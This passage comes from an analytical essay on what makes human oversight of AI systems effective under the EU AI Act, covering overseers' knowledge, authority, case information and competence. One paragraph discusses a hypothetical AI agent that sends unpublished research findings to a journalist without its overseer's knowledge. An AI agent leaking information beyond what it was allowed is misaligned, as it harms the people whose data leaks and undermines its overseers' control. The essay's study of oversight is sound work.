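It is harder to classify an overseer who regularly prevents harm without understanding the risk. Suppose a temporary worker in the benefits office is told only to send back every file with an empty income field. He does not know that the system treats an empty field as a sign of fraud. Each time he follows the instruction, he prevents a wrongful decision, and he does so reliably. Sterz and colleagues expect an overseer to know about the risk and how to mitigate it, but he knows only how to mitigate it. Either his knowledge is sufficient for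 this single risk, in which case "sufficient" can mean very little, or the definition excludes someone who is doing useful work. It may be best to describe him as half of a team with whoever wrote the instruction and understood the reason for it.

Teams raise a more general difficulty, because the definition is about a single person. Suppose a hospital analyst notices that the triage tool keeps missing strokes in younger patients but has no authority to stop it, while the medical director can suspend the tool but never sees the data. Neither meets all four conditions. If the analyst writes to the director and she suspends the tool, they have mitigated the risk together. The definition still covers this case, because the director gains the missing knowledge by reading the message and then meets every condition herself.

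The definition works less well if the hospital's rules require two directors to sign a suspension. Both may know about the strokes and want to act, but neither has the causal power to do it alone, so under the definition there is no effective overseer even while they are signing. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions. They left out group responsibility for simplicity and say that one could adapt their account to include it. In an adapted version, it would not be enough for the group's members to have the four qualities between them, because an analyst whose messages nobody reads contributes nothing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they tried out the template for documenting oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their hiring case had two designated overseers, and writing down their roles revealed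 a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

In the third case, the recruiter overseeing the tool has training, time, authority and goodwill. But the tool's text recognition has turned "2014" into "2024" in one CV, which removes ten years of experience. Her screen shows only the processed version, so nobody in her position could notice the error, and the applicant is rejected.

Whether the overseer was effective depends on what "epistemic access" means. If it means knowing enough about the case at hand, she lacked it, and her oversight of this applicant was ineffective through no fault of her own. The four conditions then come close to guaranteeing success, but nobody can say in advance whether an overseer meets them, because that depends on which errors occur. If it means being well informed in general, her employer can check it before she starts, but she can then meet all four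 conditions and still not prevent the harm. The definition refers to the overseer's "decision situation", which favours the first reading. Anyone who wants to use the conditions to select or train overseers needs the second reading, and should not assume that meeting the conditions guarantees success.

### How a good overseer can miss half the errors

The four conditions also interact, and invented figures help to show how. Suppose the tool misjudges 100 of the 2,000 applications. To correct an error, the recruiter has to notice that something is odd, interpret it correctly, decide to act, and act in time. These steps roughly follow the cycle of monitoring, risk assessment, decision and intervention in Gaube and colleagues. She notices 90% of the errors. She correctly interprets 80% of those she has noticed, decides to act on 70% of those she has interpreted correctly, and acts in time in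 90% of the cases in which she has decided to act. Because each figure is conditional on the step before, they can simply be multiplied:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.4536

She corrects about 45 of the 100 errors, even though she succeeds at least 70% of the time at every step. To correct 90 with the same success rate at every step, she would need a rate of about 97%.

Noticing and interpreting depend mostly on epistemic access, though noticing also depends on attention, which is part of self-control. Deciding depends on intentions and self-control, and acting in time depends on causal power. If any step is zero, the product is zero, so excellent explanations cannot compensate for a missing override. The figures can also guide spending. Training the overseer to notice every error would raise the total from 45 to 50. Raising the share of recognised errors on which she decides to act from 70%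 to 80% would raise it to 52, and might require only that her manager stop asking her to justify every override.

The recruiter can also add errors by overriding correct rankings. If she overrides 3% of the 1,900 correct ones, she adds 57 errors to the 55 tool errors she missed. The total is then 112 misjudged applicants, compared with 100 from the tool alone.

### Effectiveness as reduced harm

Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness in a way that accounts for such mistakes. Their working definition describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, with the goal of sufficiently mitigating its risks. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The recruiter made things worse by a simple count of errors, but she may still have reduced harm if the errors differed in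 severity. This could be the case if the 45 people she rescued would have lost a job they deserved, while most of her 57 mistakes gave a weaker candidate an interview.

The paper distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways of being effective. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when the ranking tool cannot read a foreign diploma and passes the file to the recruiter. She needs to understand the situation well enough to take over safely, but she does not have to find the problem herself. Error detection requires her to spot inadequate outputs that the system presents as normal and decide whether to override them. How well this can work depends partly on whether the errors are detectable, so the applicant with the garbled date would count against the arrangement but not against her. Synergy requires her to override bad outputs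 and leave good ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

Critics of human oversight doubt that organisations can achieve synergy reliably, and Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed. They mention one promising technique, in which a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides by itself, and if it has several, a human chooses among them. This makes joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But it works by limiting the human's options, and Article 14(4)(d) requires that she be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". A high-risk system built this way would need to let her reject all the proposed answers when she thinks they are wrong.

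Article 14 probably does not require synergy. Paragraph 2 aims to reduce the risks of using the system, and a recruiter can do that even if the recruiter and the system together perform no better than a recruiter working alone. Error detection seems closer to what paragraph 4 describes, since point (a) refers to detecting and addressing anomalies. A handover alone would rarely be enough for a system whose worst errors look like normal outputs.

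Baum and Langer worked on both definitions, which are less opposed than they appear. Gaube and colleagues keep the four conditions, but as factors that make monitoring and intervention succeed. The Dagstuhl working group on definitions likewise held that oversight is effective only when it sufficiently reduces the risks, and treated epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions as factors that shape effectiveness. This claim is weaker than the original "if and only if", and probably better. It fits the cases of the two directors who sign together and the well-qualified recruiter facing an undetectable error. However, reduced harm can be hard to observe before any harm has happened, whereas an employer can check an overseer's knowledge and powers on her first day.

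### How the conditions map onto Articles 14 and 26

Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with the Act and find that two of them match it well. The table follows their comparison but goes a little further on Article 26(2). They say only that the article requires epistemic access and causal power, while the table also assigns its individual terms to the conditions and connects "support" with self-control.

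| Condition | Article 14(4) | Article 26(2) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | (d) disregard, override or reverse the output; (e) intervene or stop the system | "authority" | Close |
| Epistemic access | (a) understand and monitor the system; (c) interpret its output; partly (b) awareness of automation bias | "competence", "training" | Close, but without any mention of the input |
| Self-control | (d) and (e), since the overseer must be able to decide and act; partly (b) | Perhaps "support", if it includes reasonable hours | Indirect |
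| Fitting intentions | Nothing direct; at most (b) | Nothing | Almost none |

Even where Article 14(4) closely matches the definition, it requires only that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, while the definition requires that they actually have the knowledge and the power. If the ranking tool comes with an excellent manual that the recruiter has never opened, the provider may well have complied, but the recruiter still lacks epistemic access.

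Sterz and colleagues worked with a text that the European Parliament had approved but the Council had not yet adopted. The wording they quote for points (a) to (e) is identical to the current text on the European Commission's page. In the words that introduce the list, they quote "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", whereas the current text stops after "proportionate". This difference probably does not matter, because paragraph 3 still ties the oversight measures to the context of use. Their criticisms therefore still apply to the current law.

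One criticism is that the list in Article 14(4) is uneven. An engineer could easily install the "stop" button in point (e), while "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" in point (a) could mean many things. Sterz and colleagues see the list as a loose collection of items that seemed useful to the legislators, and they worry about what happens when standardisation bodies turn it into technical standards. Following such a standard creates only a presumption of conformity, and a court could still find that the oversight fails the overarching requirement in paragraph 1. The criticism is fair, although point (e) is less rigid than it sounds because it also allows "a similar procedure". Sterz and colleagues concede that their own definition is no more precise, since it relies on words like "sufficient" and "fitting", but they consider this vagueness necessary for a definition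 that has to cover both surgical robots and ranking tools.

They also find it odd that point (b) singles out automation bias, since people have many other biases, and exhaustion or lack of motivation can do as much damage. One could add that point (b) warns only against trusting the system too much. The recruiter's 57 mistaken overrides came from trusting it too little, and nothing in Article 14(4) addresses that directly. In defence of the drafters, over-reliance is the bias that most obviously leads an overseer to approve the system's outputs without scrutiny.

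A more useful criticism is that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input. Point (c) requires that the recruiter be able to interpret the score correctly, but she could know exactly what a score of 82 means without knowing that the tool had misread the date on the CV. Other parts of the Act help a little. Article 26(4), as given on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. But this duty falls on the organisation and does not let the overseer see the data in the case before her. Understanding the system's limitations under point (a) arguably also includes knowing which inputs it handles badly. Sterz and colleagues argue that people who work through points (a) to (e) may overlook the input, though they would think of it at once if they asked what an overseer needs to know.

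The largest gap concerns intentions. Sterz and colleagues attribute it to the Act's focus on what people do rather than what they intend. They suggest that the heavy penalties in Article 99 partly compensate by encouraging compliance. The penalties help only indirectly, because the duties in Articles 14 and 26 bind providers and deployers, and a recruiter who doesn't care about oversight breaches neither article. Article 14(2) probably comes closest to addressing intentions, since it says that oversight "shall aim" to prevent or minimise risks, but the person carrying out the oversight may not share that aim. It would also be difficult to write a law that tested an employee's sincerity. An organisation can, however, influence the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of work design, concedes that designers may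 be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

### Oversight for fairness or accountability

All this assumes that oversight aims to mitigate risk. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer and one of the seven researchers behind the four conditions, named other aims of oversight, including trustworthiness, human autonomy and accountability. She added that the AI Act's concept of oversight is much narrower. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) ask what oversight would have to look like if its purpose were fairness, which they understand as non-discrimination, as accountability and as empathy.

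Non-discrimination changes the least, because it is a fundamental right and Article 14(2) already aims to protect those. But it does change what the overseer needs to know. Corrêa and colleagues argue that she needs to know the context, including the groups of people the system affects. They also distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where different groups get proportionally similar outcomes. A recruiter who reads one file at a time can partly check individual fairness, but she could find every decision defensible and not see that applicants over fifty do worse as a group. Someone has to look at the results across all applicants, and causal power then means being able to have the tool changed, since overriding one ranking will not remove the pattern.

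If the aim is accountability, the overseer is there to explain a decision and answer for it, and no longer needs fitting intentions. The racist admissions officer is a terrible safeguard, but the university can hold him to account because he knew what he was doing and could have done otherwise. An automatic filter that removed every discriminatory ranking would mitigate the risk perfectly but leave nobody to answer for the decisions. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the Act may put accountability in the wrong place. It distributes tasks among providers, deployers and overseers without making sure that each has the capacity to carry them out, and the overseer is the weakest of the three.

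Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further in separating accountability from what a person knows at the time. They discuss AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. In their example, a research-group lead lets an agent handle dozens of messages an hour, too many to review without losing the benefit of having it. She oversees it mainly by setting rules and limits beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards. Suppose the agent sends unpublished findings to a journalist. She did not know about the message and could not have stopped it, so she lacked two of the conditions for responsibility at that moment. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. An organisation could therefore be clear about who is accountable and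 still be poorly able to prevent the next leak.

Empathy affects which overrides count as mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home, and so extends deadlines or offers another form of assessment. An AI system that graded the student's work as poor may have graded it correctly, in which case somebody counting errors would record the teacher's decision as an unnecessary intervention. Some of the recruiter's 57 overrides might also look better if empathy motivated them, for instance if she invited a man whose CV has a two-year gap because he was nursing his mother.

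Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act supports these three kinds of fairness only in part. They note, among other reasons, that Article 14 does not expressly mention organisational measures and that providers and deployers have no general duty to work out the oversight measures together. Meeting the other aims is also not enough to meet the aim in Article 14(2). For example, a supermarket chain may be able to name a manager who answers for every rejection, and its recruiters may treat applicants kindly, but it still falls short of that aim if none of them notices that the tool is marking down people over fifty.

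## Information about the system and about the case

Epistemic access covers knowledge of the system and knowledge of the case. Knowledge of the system includes what its developers built it for, where it tends to fail and what a score of 82 means. Knowledge of the case includes facts such as whether the applicant ranked 340th really has ten years of experience. An overseer can have one without the other. The supermarket's recruiter may have studied the whole manual but know nothing about that applicant, while a store manager who once employed him knows his work but not how the tool scores people. The AI Act is fairly detailed about knowledge of the system but contains almost nothing about knowledge of the case.

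### What the provider has to explain

The two abilities in Article 14(4) that are about understanding, points (a) and (c), both concern the system and its output. Article 13, on the information that providers owe to deployers, follows the same pattern. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that contain at least:

- the intended purpose, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and known circumstances that may reduce it;
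- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups, and specifications for the input data;
- where applicable, information that helps to explain or interpret the output;
- the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

The list also includes practical matters such as contact details and maintenance, but no item concerns the facts of an individual case, because the provider writes the instructions before there are any cases. The input specifications come closest. A benefits agency might learn from them that the income field must contain a monthly amount, but not that somebody has entered a yearly one. Logs are similarly limited, because they can show what went into the system but not whether it was true.

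### A benefits officer with a risk score and no file

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that estimates how likely each claim is to be fraudulent. The officer who oversees it sees a name, a score of 0.83, and buttons to stop the payment or let it continue. He is well trained and knows that 40% of past claims with similar scores were fraudulent, which is the kind of information Article 13 is meant to give him. From this he can infer that about 60 of every 100 such claimants are innocent, but not which ones. Stopping all 100 payments would wrong about 60 people, while stopping none would let about 40 frauds continue.

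Showing the officer the data behind the score would help him catch some of the errors. For example, three innocent claimants might have high scores. One has an income recorded as ten times too high because of a misplaced comma. Another has an empty address field because the authorities protect her address. The third left his job in March, but his former employer still reports wages for him. The first two cases are adapted from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's examples of how algorithms go wrong. The officer would probably spot the misplaced comma, since few people who earn €18,500 a month claim benefits. He might guess why the address field is empty if he knew that some addresses are secret. But the third record looks normal, so he would have no reason to doubt it.

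An officer who sees only a score and its data can discover errors in the data that look odd, but not other errors. If everything the officer sees comes from the recorded data, two claimants with the same record look the same to him, even if one is hiding a job and the other is the victim of an employer's mistake. Whatever rule he follows, he will treat them alike and get one of them wrong. More training or a better explanation of the score will not help him tell them apart, because these only improve his understanding of the same record.

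The assessor needs information from a source other than the system, such as a dismissal letter or a phone call to the claimant. The paper file may not be enough, because it contains the same error if the agency used it for the system's data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore asks organisations whether their assessors have more information than the algorithm, whether they can obtain it if not, and whether they can correct or add to the algorithm's data. According to Digital Policy Alert, the authority's final guidance also requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

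More information can also cause problems. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people bring their own biases to additional facts, that too much data can overwhelm them, and that data protection law limits what they may collect. Requests for more documents can also burden the claimant. These are good reasons to let the officer look further when a case calls for it, rather than require him to gather everything about everyone.

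Knowledge of the case cannot replace knowledge of the system either, because discrimination against a group rarely shows in a single file. In its advice on risk selection, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) requires that the risk of discriminatory processing be examined and dealt with in advance and reassessed periodically.

### Whether checking the facts defeats the purpose

One objection is that an agency buys such a system to save work. If the officer has to establish the facts of every case himself, the agency might as well let him decide without a score.

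The strength of this reply depends on what the system is for, and it fails when the system is used to select claims for an officer to examine. Suppose the agency has 10,000 claims and a proper examination takes 40 minutes. If the officer had to examine all of them, that would take about 6,667 hours and the system would save nothing. If the system selects 600 claims for examination, the officer needs 400 hours, a saving of 94%, and no claimant loses money because of a score alone.

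The ranking tool is harder to oversee, because the people it harms are mostly those it does not select. If the recruiter examines only the top 100 of the 2,000 applicants, she will never see a good candidate ranked 340th. Examining everyone would defeat the purpose of the tool, but she could examine a random sample of 100 from the remaining 1,900. If the tool has misjudged 5% of those 1,900, or 95 people, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Assuming that she recognises the errors she sees, she will almost certainly learn that the tool makes them, but she can expect to find only about five of the 95 misjudged applicants. Sampling therefore lets her learn about the system from facts about individual cases, but leaves most of the individual mistakes uncorrected.

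The deployer can also let the people affected do some of the checking. If the benefits agency sent claimants the data it held about them before stopping a payment, the man who left his job in March could point out the mistake, with little work for the officer. This doesn't work for someone who cannot understand the letter or never receives it, but it gives the agency an option besides re-examining everything or trusting the record.

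### Passenger data and individual review

EU law already requires a person to review individual cases in some settings. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which automatically compares them with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In June 2022, the Court of Justice held in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) that the directive is compatible with fundamental rights under a strict interpretation that relies heavily on human review.

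Before the unit passes a match to the police or another authority, its staff must review it individually by non-automated means. The Court explained that errors were unavoidable because the analysis uses unverified data and predetermined models and criteria. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing were false matches. If reviewers had simply approved every match, they would have wrongly passed on all of those people.

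The reviewers may therefore transfer a match only if they find something in the case that can support a reasonable suspicion. The authority that receives the match must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one. The Court also wanted clear, objective criteria for the review, so that staff in the same unit would work in the same way and could check for discrimination.

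The court also connected this review to knowledge of the system. It held that the directive rules out self-learning technology that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. One of its reasons was that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could make individual review pointless. A reviewer who knows the passenger's circumstances but not the reason for the match does not know what suspicion to confirm or dispel.

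The judgment's passages on review do not list the sources that staff must consult, and a reviewer who only reread the booking data would be in much the same position as the benefits officer. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court did not say how many false positives would make a system disproportionate.

The judgment does not interpret Article 14. The directive requires individual review, while the AI Act has no equivalent general rule, and the case concerned the continuous surveillance of air passengers, which the Court considered a serious interference with their rights. But the Court's reasoning also applies to other systems. If a benefits agency scores claimants on unverified data, errors arise from the same source, and the same remedy would work.

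### Two people and one photograph

The AI Act contains one express requirement to check the individual case, the two-person rule in Article 14(5). It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. In the text on the European Commission page, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match. Each of them has to look at the match and judge whether it is the right person, which they cannot do from the system's error rate alone.

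Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify a match separately, which matters because a second check adds little if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each verifier misses 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a false match in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the second verifier sees the first one's verdict and follows it, the figure stays at 20%. It can also stay close to 20% if neither knows the other's verdict but both are looking at the same blurred photograph, and Article 14(5) does not require them to use different sources of information. Under Recital 73, one of the two may also be the person operating the system, and it may be sufficient for the logs to record the two verifications automatically.

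The requirement for two verifiers does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception may remove the safeguard where people need it most. The rest of Article 14 still applies, however, and it would be hard to call an officer's oversight effective if they had no means of checking a match before acting on it.

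### Whether "effectively" covers the facts of the case

Article 14(5) supports an argument against a general right to case information. The legislators required verification of individual outputs for only one type of system, so one could argue that overseers of other systems need only the understanding described in Article 14(4)(a) and (c). Article 13 fits this reading, and so does the fact that Article 14 binds the provider, who has no access to the benefits agency's files.

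The wording of Article 14(4) supports the opposite reading. Under point (a), monitoring should help the overseer detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a wrong score often looks anomalous only when compared with the facts of the case. Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation". The benefits officer has a button for this, but he cannot tell one situation from another, so he has no basis for deciding when to press it. Under paragraph 2, oversight should also aim to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and in his job the main risk is that individual people wrongly lose their income.

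The argument from Article 14(5) is weaker than it looks. That paragraph adds its two-verifier rule "in addition" to the other oversight measures, so overseers of systems outside the rule may still need access to the facts. A provider that does not know the case files can still build a screen that shows the input data and links to the file, and it can list access to independent records among the measures that the deployer must implement under Article 14(3)(b).

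On the most convincing reading, "effectively" requires that the overseer have some way of finding out the facts if the system's remaining risk lies in individual wrong outputs that she could not recognise from the output and its data. It does not require her to check every case. She hardly needs this when failures are immediately visible, as when a robot arm moves towards a colleague. No court has confirmed this reading, and technical standards may take a different approach. The draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) was still under development in December 2025, according to guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

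### Available, detected and correctly interpreted

Having access to information does not mean that the overseer will use it well. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to a signal detection task, in which a person looks for faint evidence of a problem among many things that are perfectly normal. She collects cues until they seem strong enough to justify intervening. They identify three preconditions for doing this successfully:

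- Information availability means that the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. Among the cues they mention are broken rules of the field, valid confidence estimates, and discrepancies between the system's output and an external benchmark.
- Information detection means that the overseer can notice these cues and tell them apart from everything else on the screen. A cluttered interface, too little time or poor training can prevent it.
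- Information interpretation means that she weighs the cues correctly and judges how likely and how serious the problem is. Her experience and prior beliefs affect this, and so does what she thinks a mistake would cost.

The benefits officer's monitoring fails at availability, and training him in detection or interpretation cannot fix that. If the agency gives him the files in a different program with its own login, the information is formally available, but an officer with a long queue may rarely open that program. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when cues are spread across systems. If the agency puts the dismissal letter on the same screen as the score, he will probably detect it. He may still misread it, because interpretation depends on domain expertise, such as knowing that employers sometimes go on reporting wages by mistake.

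The USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, in which the American warship shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft, illustrates the middle step. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the disaster to a badly designed interface that did not make the aircraft's movement clear, so the crew had to compare data manually and do calculations in their heads or on scrap paper. They had the numbers they needed to work out what the aircraft was doing, but not in a form that people could easily use under pressure.

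The provider and deployer also share responsibility for the three preconditions. The provider decides which inputs and confidence estimates appear on the screen, while only the deployer can connect the screen to its own records or let the officer telephone a claimant. An authority that finds an overseer badly informed should therefore ask which precondition was not met before it decides who is at fault.

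### What explanations can add

An explanation of a single output seems to belong to both kinds of knowledge. "Flagged because of a monthly income of €18,500" is about one claimant, but it describes him only as the system has recorded him. Such an explanation can still help the officer choose which of perhaps a hundred fields to check, and in this case it would lead the officer to the misplaced comma. For the man whose former employer is still reporting wages, the explanation would be "flagged because of undeclared wages". This accurately explains the score, but it makes the accusation sound better founded than it is.

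The evidence gives little reason to expect explanations alone to solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues, citing eight publications from 2022 to 2026, describe the effectiveness of explanations as restricted and conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. Sterz and colleagues are a little more hopeful and say that suitable explanations could arguably improve epistemic access, but they also report that the benefits of related measures, such as training overseers or adding confidence scores to outputs, seem inconsistent. Neither paper shows that explanations are useless, but the findings are a reason not to treat an explanation feature as proof that the overseer is well informed, particularly since Article 13 requires information about such features only "where applicable".

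### Judging the case before seeing the score

Recording the overseer's own view before she sees the output can help with role duality and may guard against anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first thing one learns. An officer who reads "potential fraudster" before opening a file will probably read the file differently. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an experiment by Green and Chen (2021), who found that assessors were more likely to judge something a risk when the result included an algorithm's risk score.

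This finding supports hiding the score at first, but only indirectly. It shows that scores influence people, but scores are meant to do that, and seeing more risk is an improvement where the risk really is higher. To show that judging first leads to better decisions, an experiment would have to compare people who commit to a judgment before seeing the score with people who see it immediately, on cases where the correct answer is known.

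The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes judging first mainly as a test. An assessor makes several decisions before the algorithm provides any input, and the organisation compares them with the algorithm's output. The authority calls this cognitive forcing and uses it to find out whether there is enough room for human discretion. Suppose the benefits officer decides 50 claims without the scores, then sees the scores and changes 12 of his decisions to agree with the system. These changes show that the system influences him, but the agency would have to investigate the 12 claims properly to find out whether he was right to change them. If he was right about nine and wrong about three, the scores improved his decisions overall but left three claimants with wrong decisions.

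Judging every case before seeing the score takes extra time, so an office with thousands of claims can more realistically do this for a sample. The officer also needs access to the facts. If he has only a score and no file, he has nothing on which to base his own view before he sees the score.

Even an overseer who has already formed a view may abandon it after seeing an algorithm's output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes, from experience, that the applicant lacks leadership qualities. She then learns that an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. Although she has met the applicant, she may start to doubt herself, because a number is easier to defend than an impression.

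## Competence and domain expertise

Whether the assessor should give up her impression of the job applicant depends on how well she judges leadership and how well an algorithm can predict it from a cover letter. She needs competence in the subject to judge leadership well, and competence in the particular system to know how far to trust its prediction. Overseers also need some competence in the law and the values at stake, because a ranking can predict performance well and still discriminate.

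### Subject, system and values

The supermarket's recruiter could have one of these competences without the others. After fifteen years in retail hiring, she can tell from a CV who will cope with the work, but she may not know that the tool scores foreign diplomas badly. She may also notice that it marks down people with gaps in their CVs and find this sensible, without realising that such gaps are more common among women and that penalising them may amount to indirect discrimination.

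People with different competences catch different errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, discusses a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sánchez observes that clinicians can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use of the model did not reveal that its risk estimates were deteriorating. Someone who is not qualified to treat patients can find such a pattern by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients.

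### What Article 26(2) adds to AI literacy

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training but does not specify in what. The best clue is the word "necessary", because the competence an overseer needs depends on the task. To understand a system's limitations and interpret its output, as Article 14(4) envisages, an overseer needs competence in the system. To decide when to override it, she usually needs to know the subject. Since oversight also aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights, someone must be able to recognise those risks. Article 26(2) therefore probably requires all three kinds of competence, in proportions that vary with the system. For example, overseeing a surgical robot requires more knowledge of surgery and less knowledge of discrimination law than overseeing a ranking tool.

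One person need not have all the competences that oversight requires. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements in which an operator monitors single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. Each person needs to be competent for their own part and know when to call on the others.

The Act mentions training separately from competence, so an overseer needs both. A radiologist with thirty years of practice does not meet the requirement if nobody has taught her how the new tool fails. A two-day course on the tool is also not enough for someone who lacks a radiologist's expertise.

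The AI-literacy duty in Article 4 is broader and much less demanding. It covers every kind of AI system, including chatbots, and extends to contractors who use AI for an organisation. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. According to *AI literacy*, a guidance page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, organisations may choose the format and need no certificate. But they must consider what their staff already know, the context of use and the people affected.

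The AI literacy duty that Article 4 places on organisations was nearly removed in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed removing it and having the Commission and the member states encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, reworded as one to "support" literacy, and the final text closely follows Parliament's version.

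If the recruiter attends a good course on the ranking tool but learns nothing, the chain may well have complied with Article 4, which requires it to take suitable measures but not to guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy. It would still fall short of Article 26(2), which requires the person overseeing the tool to have the necessary competence.

Articles 4 and 26(2) are better read together as setting a low general duty for all staff and a higher one for overseers. Under Recital 91, in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers should have "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". A deployer could use this wording to argue that, if literacy is the core of competence and Article 4 no longer requires any particular level of it, Article 26(2) cannot require one either. But the recital applies the "adequate level"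 to overseers specifically, and "in particular" implies that literacy is only part of what they need.

Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes three tiers: general awareness for all staff, knowledge of a system's limits and failure modes for those who use it at work, and "deep system-specific competence" for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. The top tier includes recognising malfunction and drift, detecting bias and knowing when to intervene. The European Commission's *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers*, which predates the amendment, warned that having staff read the instructions for use might not be enough even for ordinary literacy.

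### Why competence is missing from the four conditions

The law names competence, but Sterz and colleagues treat it as a cause of effective oversight rather than part of its definition. Competent overseers are more likely to gain and keep epistemic access, stay in control of themselves and use their causal power in the right way. Without competence, overseers are unlikely to be effective, "if they even can be effective at all".

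It makes sense not to add competence as a fifth condition, because it would overlap with the other four and would tempt organisations to treat a diploma as proof of effective oversight. For example, a brilliant radiologist who cannot see the scan cannot oversee the system effectively. An organisation would discover this problem by asking what she knows about the case, not whether she is competent.

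However, an employer choosing an overseer in advance can assess only a lasting ability to deal with a range of cases, which is what "competence" ordinarily means. If a colleague tells a novice that a particular scan shows a bleed, the novice has all the knowledge he needs for that scan, but nobody would put him in charge of the next hundred. The definition also refers to "sufficient knowledge", which doesn't describe practical skill well, since an experienced radiologist often sees that something is wrong before she can say why. A definition of effective oversight can therefore reasonably leave out competence, but it would be a mistake for a law about whom to appoint to do so.

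### Whether experts oversee better

Evidence from radiology suggests that expertise in the subject helps make an overseer competent but is not enough on its own. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience who read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group read only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

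Experts fared better in a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable in cases where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers | Without AI | With the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
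| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the exact figures mean little, though the pattern matches the mammogram experiment. The very experienced readers in the last row may have considered each false finding and rejected it, or they may have ignored the AI, and these figures don't show which. Ignoring the AI would protect readers from its false alarms, but they would also gain nothing from its correct findings.

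Even people who know the right answer sometimes follow a wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next, while seeing risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had chosen the correct category despite a wrong estimate, the resident changed the recommendation to follow the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. The residents who followed the wrong estimate knew enough to classify the image but did not apply that knowledge to the recommendation, which is what matters for the patient. A test of their subject knowledge alone would have missed this problem.

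General training about AI is not a reliable remedy. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Untrained physicians might have done worse, so the trial does not show that such training is useless, but it suggests that a deployer should not rely on an Article 4 course to prepare someone for oversight. Practice on the system's own mistakes is more promising and builds competence in that particular system. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors during training can become better at spotting them later.

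Almost all of this evidence comes from doctors reading images, often in simulations, and Sánchez cautions that studies of harm from reliance on AI are small or limited in design. Applying the percentages to recruiters or benefits officers would be risky. Hiring experts may even be at a disadvantage, because they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done, whereas a radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether she was right.

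### Loss of skill through routine use
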